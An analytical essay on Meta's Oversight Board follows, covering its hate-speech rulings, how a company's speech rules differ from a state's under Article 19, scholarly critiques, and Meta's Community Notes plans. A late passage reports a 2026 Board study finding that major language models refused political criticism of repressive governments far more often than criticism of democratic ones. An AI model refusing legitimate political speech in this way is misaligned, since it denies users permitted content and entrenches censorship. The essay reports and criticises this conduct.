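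In *South Africa slurs* (September 2021), the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's removal of a political post that contained the country's most charged racial slur. The user argued that black South Africans had grown poorer since 1994, then directed insults, including the slur, at those who think that living among white people raises their status. The Board acknowledged that the post discussed important issues and that Facebook's ban on slurs does not require incitement. It wrote that such a ban would "raise concerns" if a government imposed it, "particularly if enforced through criminal or civil sanctions". It again relied on local history, here apartheid, and observed that the user could have made the same argument without the slur.

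The Oversight Board does not accept every entry on Meta's list of slurs. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, it overturned the removal of a comment that called a group of Kenyan voters "tugeges". The word was negative but did not inherently create an atmosphere of discriminatory exclusion and intimidation.

In *Zwarte Piet* and *South Africa Slurs*, the Board upheld Facebook's decisions to remove content. In *Knin Cartoon*, of June 2022, it faulted Meta for leaving a post up. A Croatian page had posted an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" in which ethnic Serbs from the town of Knin appeared as rats. About 40 moderators found no violation before Meta removed it. The Board considered the cartoon hate speech and a violent threat, because it celebrated the forced removal of Knin's Serbs and "may contribute to a climate where people feel justified in attacking this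 group".

A state might well be able to restrict a cartoon that celebrates driving out an ethnic group. But asking whether speech contributes to a climate is a much looser test than the Rabat Plan's, which asks whether there is a reasonable probability of action against the group. The Board wrote that it had used the Plan while allowing for the differences between states and businesses. Douek counts this among several cursory remarks on the subject.

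By 2025 the Oversight Board was also using cumulative harm as an argument for requiring Meta to remove political speech. In a ruling on two posts about immigration to the EU, it overturned Meta's decisions to leave them up, and the majority considered it appropriate for Meta to take account of how hateful posts accumulate. A minority would have allowed removal only for incitement to likely and imminent violence or discrimination, and pointed out that the posts had called only for participation in an election and in public debate. The minority in *Zwarte Piet* had raised essentially the same objection, but this time the Board ordered Meta to remove the posts.

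### How companies and states differ as regulators of speech

Letting Meta remove speech that a state may not ban requires a justification based on how companies differ from states, and Douek lists several candidates. A state can fine or imprison people, and its sanctions usually carry a stigma that a company's do not, although a platform can cut people off from their income and friends. Free speech law guards especially against governments suppressing opinions they dislike, while the usual worry about a company is that commercial interests will skew its decisions. Governments know more about national security, while Meta knows more about how people abuse its products. Opening an account elsewhere is easier than emigrating. A platform also has finer tools than a state and can see more of what is going on. Companies have speech or business rights of their own, which should give them some latitude,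 though it is unclear how much.

Some of these differences, namely milder sanctions, easier exit and the company's own rights, favour a looser standard for companies. Finer tools favour a stricter one, because a company that can label a post or show it to fewer people should less often need to remove it. Easier exit matters less on a platform that the Oversight Board described in the Trump ruling as "virtually indispensable" for political discourse. Commercial motives can lead a company to remove too much or too little, depending on what its advertisers and users want.

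The *Zwarte Piet* majority gave some explanation for departing from the rules for states, although Douek complains that it neither explained nor justified the departure. One of the majority's reasons, the difficulty of judging intent at scale, depends on what kind of regulator Facebook is. A moderator working through a queue of reports cannot hear evidence about why a parent filmed a child with Zwarte Piet, as a court can.

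But the criticism is right about the majority's main reason. If images of blackface do harm by accumulating, they do so on television and in shop windows as well as on Facebook, so a state could give the same reason for a ban. Cumulative harm might be a reason to restrict such images, but it doesn't explain why a company is allowed to restrict them when a state is not.

The remark about sanctions in *South Africa Slurs* comes closer to an explanation. If the difference depends on the sanction, Meta may remove more than a state may ban because losing a post harms the speaker much less than a fine or a conviction. The Oversight Board did not develop this argument, which would have to account for repeated violations, since several removals can lead to the loss of an account, a much greater harm than losing one post.

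Helfer and Land are more hopeful, because they think the Board is uniquely placed to explain how rules made for states apply to social media companies, and that it can do so gradually, one decision at a time. On this view, a gap in a single ruling matters less if a pattern emerges from many. In at least one such pattern, the Board is readier to accept a removal when the speaker has another way to make the point. The Dutch user could celebrate without blackface, and the South African user could argue without the slur. In the immigration case, the Board suggested that users who accuse members of a group should make clear, with a word such as "some", that they mean less than half of it. Meta could apply this pattern as a working principle, but that would not explain why a company may insist on different words when a state may not.

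The UK riots ruling adds little to the explanation. The Oversight Board quoted the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, who holds that companies must "assess the same kind of questions" as governments. It also repeated the Rapporteur's view that a company should explain in advance where its rules differ from international standards, but it did not examine whether Meta had done this for its hateful conduct rule. In *Zwarte Piet*, four years earlier, the Board had at least recommended that Facebook link its blackface rule to the reasons for it.

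### The risk that governments borrow the looser standard

The lack of explanation could also affect people who never use Meta's platforms. Helfer and Land list "negative spillover" among the risks of the Board's work. A government that wanted to ban insulting speech could quote the Board's finding that a removal was necessary and proportionate under Article 19, and leave out that the Board was judging a company. Douek notes that one state institution, Israel's Supreme Court, has cited the Board, although only as an example of the due process Meta offers its users.

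The danger that governments will cite the Board's rulings to justify their own bans depends a good deal on how the Board words them. *Zwarte Piet* would be awkward to cite because the Board wrote plainly that a state could not impose such a ban. *South Africa Slurs* offers a weaker safeguard because the Board wrote only that a government ban would "raise concerns".

The UK riots ruling may be the easiest to misuse. The Oversight Board listed the six Rabat factors without mentioning that experts had drawn them up for criminal offences. It found that the factors supported removal but made no separate finding on intent. A prosecutor could cite the ruling to argue that intent hardly counts under the Rabat Plan, even though the experts insisted on intent and meant the plan to stop governments from abusing incitement laws. The Board could make such misuse harder by adding a sentence to each ruling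 of this kind that states which parts of its reasoning would not justify a restriction by a state.

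## Scholars' arguments for and against the standard

The risk that governments will borrow the Board's reasoning is worth taking only if the standard is sound. Scholars have disputed all four premises of the case for it: that Meta has a responsibility to align its rules with Article 19, that human rights law gives usable answers about speech, that a private body of experts may interpret that law, and that applying it changes what Meta does.

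Some of the standard's defenders have a stake in it. Evelyn Aswad, who argued in 2018 that companies should base their speech rules on international law, has sat on the Board. When Laurence Helfer and Land published their article, Helfer was serving on the UN Human Rights Committee, whose commentary the Board relies on. He wrote the article in a personal capacity.

### Whether Meta has a responsibility to follow Article 19

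In a 2018 report to the UN, Special Rapporteur David Kaye recommended that large platforms adopt human rights law as their default rules for moderating content. He later urged Facebook to build the same law into the Board's standards. Aswad and the group ARTICLE 19 based platforms' responsibility to apply this law on the UN Guiding Principles.

In *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (2023), the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin argues that this reading departs from the text and history of the Guiding Principles. Under the principles, companies should respect existing rights, and international law recognises no right to speak on a privately owned medium against its owner's editorial policy. A 2003 UN draft would have given companies the same general obligations as states, but most states and businesses opposed it, and the UN's human rights commission refused to endorse it. John Ruggie, who wrote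 the Guiding Principles after that failure, deliberately separated companies' duties from those of states. In his view, companies should consult treaties to learn which rights exist, not to find rules to apply. This separation helped the principles win support from states that had not ratified every treaty, including China, which has not ratified the ICCPR.

On Dvoskin's reading, the principles still require a good deal of a platform. For example, Facebook should have assessed how its service was spreading hatred in Myanmar. UN investigators complained that the company could not even provide figures for the country. But the principles would not require Facebook to test its speech rules against Article 19.

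Dvoskin adds that the principles apply to all companies, so if they required one to follow Article 19, the New York Times and a hotel chain would have to follow it too. Defenders of the standard cite Principle 14, under which the means of respecting rights may vary with a company's size and circumstances. Dvoskin answers that a small firm may do less checking but must respect the same rights. Even Molly Land, Helfer's co-author, has written that human rights scrutiny cannot extend to every moderation decision by every platform.

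The usual reply is that Meta has itself committed to respecting human rights. This only partly meets the objection, because Meta promised to respect rights "as set out in" the Guiding Principles, and what they set out is disputed. The Charter gives a better answer, though only for removals, because it directs the Board to consider norms protecting free expression whatever the Guiding Principles require. When the Board orders Meta to take down incitement, it can still rely on the Guiding Principles, since Dvoskin accepts that under them companies should act against speech that international law prohibits. The Board has the weakest basis for ordering Meta to remove hateful posts that fall short of incitement, such as the video of the Scottish councillor. Those orders rest mainly on Meta's own hate speech rule.

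Dvoskin also concedes that Ruggie's interpretation may not be the best and that the newer reading may serve worthy goals. Dvoskin therefore objects mainly to presenting a policy choice as something the Guiding Principles already require.

### Whether human rights law gives answers

A company that accepts this responsibility still has to know what Article 19 requires. Dvoskin takes an example from Kaye's 2018 report. Kaye wrote that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with Article 19, which casts doubt on bans on Holocaust denial. He added that anyone applying such a ban should consider the six Rabat factors. A company could read this as forbidding such bans or as permitting them in some circumstances.

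Treaties can also conflict. The convention on racial discrimination requires states to punish the spread of ideas based on racial superiority, while the ICCPR requires them to prohibit only hatred that amounts to incitement.

Dvoskin thinks defenders of the standard exploit this looseness. They answer critics who call the law vague by pointing to the many interpretations by courts and UN experts, but when critics object that those interpretations concern states, they reply that companies need not follow them exactly.

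Adapting the three-part test to a company also weakens it. Under Article 19, only a body with authority to make law may restrict speech. Meta has no such body, so the Board reduces this requirement to clarity and transparency. In every decision up to August 2022, the Board found that Facebook's rules had a legitimate aim. Dvoskin fears that little remains of the test beyond the idea that rules should reasonably serve a reasonable purpose. The 2024 ruling on the altered Biden video partly answers this concern. The Board asked what the rule aimed to do and found it incoherent, and Meta then changed it.

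Helfer and Land reply that a treaty, like a constitution, is only a starting point and can't be understood without the case law. Many courts and committees interpret the same treaties, and over time their exchanges make the law more precise, although some differences remain. Helfer and Land cite a 2022 article in which Aswad and Kaye found that UN bodies and experts had developed "an increasingly consistent set of rules" on the limits of hate speech laws. Helfer and Land also see some vagueness as an advantage because it lets judges take account of local conditions and new problems.

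This reply is strongest on questions that states and companies share, such as what counts as incitement. It is much weaker for *Zwarte Piet*, because decades of interpreting the rules for states do not establish how far a company may depart from them. The Board would have to work that out itself. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight*, criticises the Board for applying human rights law selectively but credits it with influencing Meta's policies.

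Counting citations cannot show whether the law constrains the Board, because a panel can cite a treaty that made no difference to its decision. Joan Barata reviewed in 2022 which human rights instruments the rulings cite, and according to Helfer and Land, they cite the ICCPR and the convention on racial discrimination most often. A series of rulings in which Article 19 alone determined the outcome would be better evidence, but the Navalny case was not decided that way.

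### Whether a private body may interpret this law

Dvoskin objects more broadly to what the article calls expert governance. Dvoskin argues that the Board's unelected members derive their authority from appearing to deduce decisions from a law that already expresses the global public interest. Dvoskin doubts that such an interest exists, because people will always disagree about speech and every rule favours some of them over others. If experts present their choice between these people as an application of law, that choice becomes harder to contest, and sharing power with the public seems less necessary.

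*Zwarte Piet* is Dvoskin's main example. Facebook had consulted more than 60 outside experts and groups before it banned blackface. The Board approved of the consultation but justified the ban by citing expert findings of "objective harm". In *South Africa Slurs*, too, consultation helped establish what the word meant locally, while the Board looked to a UN expert on whether Facebook could ban slurs at all. Only one commenter on *Zwarte Piet*, the law professor Sejal Parmar, analysed the case under human rights law. This suggests that most people who want to influence the Board do not base their arguments on the human rights standard it says it applies.

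In *Expertise and Participation in the Facebook Oversight Board*, Dvoskin (2023) proposes that the Board instead base its legitimacy on bringing more people into Facebook's rule-making and deferring to their judgment. The Board would set standards for who takes part and how openly. It could also ask Meta to report where the participants disagreed and whose view prevailed. Dvoskin admits that the proposal has many limitations, including the very unequal resources of civil society groups.

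Such deference would have kept the user's post down in *Protest in India against France*, where the minority wanted the Board to defer to Meta's consultations but the majority found little to support the prediction of violence. The proposal is more attractive for general rules, where the choice is between competing interests, than for factual claims that the Board can check.

Helfer and Land answer that institutions like the Board provide remedies and give people a way to press their claims, and do not try to establish incontestable truths. They compare the Board to international human rights tribunals, by which they mean both courts, such as the European Court of Human Rights, and UN committees. Like the Board, these tribunals have only the powers their creators grant them, receive far more complaints than they can handle, and have limited means of enforcing their decisions. Most have nevertheless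 gradually extended their role. Helfer and Land also stress that the Board's interpretations of human rights law are only persuasive, so no court or government has to follow them.

Comparing the Board to an international tribunal is a good response to people who dismiss it for lacking a national court's powers. It works less well against Dvoskin's argument, because many states negotiate and ratify the treaties that establish a tribunal, whereas Meta created the Board alone. Helfer and Land acknowledge that the Board is easier to ignore because it has a single creator. They also argue that users agree to the Board's review when they open an account, but people who never use Meta's platforms have not agreed to it and may still be harmed by what others post there.

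The Board also has unusual resources. Meta had given it $280 million by 2022. The European Court had a budget of €74.5 million that year and had reviewed more than 36,000 applications in 2021, compared with the Board's 20. The Board can therefore study each case closely. It also chooses its cases, while a tribunal must deal with every complaint that meets its criteria.

Helfer and Land argue that the Board's legitimacy with outsiders depends partly on its independence. Meta tested that independence in 2022, when it withdrew a request for advice on the war in Ukraine because its legal and security teams feared that Russia might use the Board's words against employees or their families. The Board accepted the withdrawal, but two months later it took up a user's appeal that raised similar issues, *Russian Poem*, and later ruled against Meta. Helfer and Land consider the Board's response astute,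 and it shows that Meta cannot keep a subject from the Board simply by declining to ask about it.

### Whether the standard changes what Meta does

Meta had complied with all of the Board's rulings on individual posts up to May 2023, according to Helfer and Land. Its record on recommendations is more mixed. Meta had implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations, according to the Board's December 2025 report, as cited in the blog post *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). Both figures are higher than those on the Board's home page, which are probably older.

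The percentage of recommendations adopted gives a clarified definition the same weight as a major policy change. The five-year report also contains some evidence of effects on users, which Douek had found lacking. After the Board ruled on the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" (literally "death to Khamenei"), Instagram posts containing it increased by 29%. This measure is more useful than a count of adopted recommendations, although events in Iran could also have affected the number of posts.

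Human rights due diligence is a harder test because it concerns Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, introduce Community Notes and allow more speech. It did not consult the Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. That April, when the Board published decisions in 11 cases, it called on Meta to assess the human rights impact of the changes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*. Due diligence is supposed to prevent harm, so an assessment begun then would have been late.

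Meta (2026) says its human rights report for 2025 is "grounded in" a risk assessment it carried out in 2022. That assessment could not have examined the effects of decisions made in 2025. Meta may have studied those effects separately, but the 2022 assessment does not meet the Board's request.

Meta asked the Board for advice before extending Community Notes abroad. Under this system, users write notes that add context to a post, and a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In November 2025 the Board agreed to advise only on which features of a country should lead Meta to leave it out and how much weight each should have. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* points out that the Board made no recommendation on whether expansion was wise or legitimate.

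In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, the Oversight Board found that notes could improve debate if they were numerous, fast and protected against manipulation, but could do serious harm under repressive governments, in some elections, and during crises and conflicts. The Board said notes may fail to correct a falsehood or may create a danger of their own, and that Meta should give more weight to the second risk. There is some evidence of failure from the 2024 UK riots. The think tank Demos, quoted by VOX-Pol, found that Community Notes had "failed to mitigate" the false information behind the unrest and that users mostly could not see them.

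The Board asked Meta to submit its criteria every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how it had applied them to each country. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta classed this recommendation as "implementing in part". It said it intended to keep the Board informed and would discuss the format of the reports, but it did not commit to the six-month schedule.

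In September 2026 Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test before expanding. However, it had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria, and it said some of the countries certainly had the risk factors it had identified. Meta can fairly say that a test is not yet an expansion, but people in those countries may be exposed to some of the risks during the test, so criteria that arrive afterwards would offer them limited protection.

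The Board also wanted evidence from the United States before any expansion. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, examined the figures Meta had released. After a year and a half, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, which is about one note for every 28 contributors. These figures measure how many people signed up, but not whether notes reach misleading posts in time or change what readers believe.

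Meta has said it wants Community Notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Yet it had told the Board that notes and fact-checking serve different purposes. The Board objected that notes often depend on fact-checkers' work, so ending fact-checking could weaken the notes too.

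After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board also asked Meta for a way to measure how well it protects elections, including figures it could share. In October 2026, the Board said Meta still had no public metrics for this (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had recently removed the account of the US protest movement "No Kings" and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president. The Board considered both actions errors.

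### Whitewashing

These episodes are relevant to the charge that Meta uses the language of human rights to improve its image and discourage regulation. Barrie Sander, whom Helfer and Land quote, warned that companies might use this language to legitimise minor reforms in place of structural ones. Critics saw signs of this in Meta's first human rights report, published in July 2022. Meta praised the Board there for defining a human rights approach to content with unprecedented rigour. Amnesty International objected that Meta had ignored the harm done by its advertising model and by algorithms that amplify hatred.

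Helfer and Land agree that the 2022 report did nothing to answer the charge. But they argue that the Board is structurally independent and that its detailed rulings make it harder for Meta to hide behind vague references to human rights. They expect credible accusations of whitewashing to diminish if Meta continues to follow most of the Board's decisions and recommendations, though they admit this is uncertain.

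The adoption figures support their optimism, but the changes of January 2025 do not. Meta can follow the Board on hundreds of specific points and still make its most important policy decisions without consulting it. Amnesty's complaint also falls largely outside the Board's powers, since the Board cannot review how Meta ranks posts in the news feed. The Board therefore constrains Meta on the matters it reviews, but its work is poor evidence that Meta respects human rights in general. Meta would be whitewashing if it used the Board's work as such evidence.

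### Extending the test beyond Meta

The Board has begun to recommend its approach to other companies. In October 2025 it published *Reasonable, Proportionate and Effective*, a report on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to identify and reduce the systemic risks of their services. In the report, the Board advised all of them on how to protect freedom of expression when they assess risks and choose countermeasures. This matters because a platform can reduce many risks simply by removing more speech. The Act also provides for certified bodies to settle disputes between users and platforms, which gives these bodies a formal public mandate that the Board lacks.

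In July 2026 the Board tested language models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The models refused to produce political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. The Board called this "censorship by proxy" and urged the companies to uphold human rights standards. Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) described the study as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta.

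The Oversight Board has promised the industry principles for using large language models to moderate content. So far it has issued a call for public comments, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October. The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new moderation system. It hopes that language models will remove less speech by mistake and explain decisions better, but it warns that they can be biased, invent facts and misread sarcasm or coded language. It has asked for advice on when a system should pass a post to a human and how outsiders could audit it.

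Better models could also change what the three-part test requires. If a model can reliably consider the context of every post, the *Zwarte Piet* majority's argument that Facebook cannot examine intent at its scale becomes much weaker.

Companies other than Meta have not signed the Board's Charter and do not have to carry out its rulings. In Europe the Board can cite their duties under the Digital Services Act. Elsewhere it has to rely on the Guiding Principles or on each company's promises. Dvoskin's objection to the new reading of those principles therefore matters more for these companies than for Meta.
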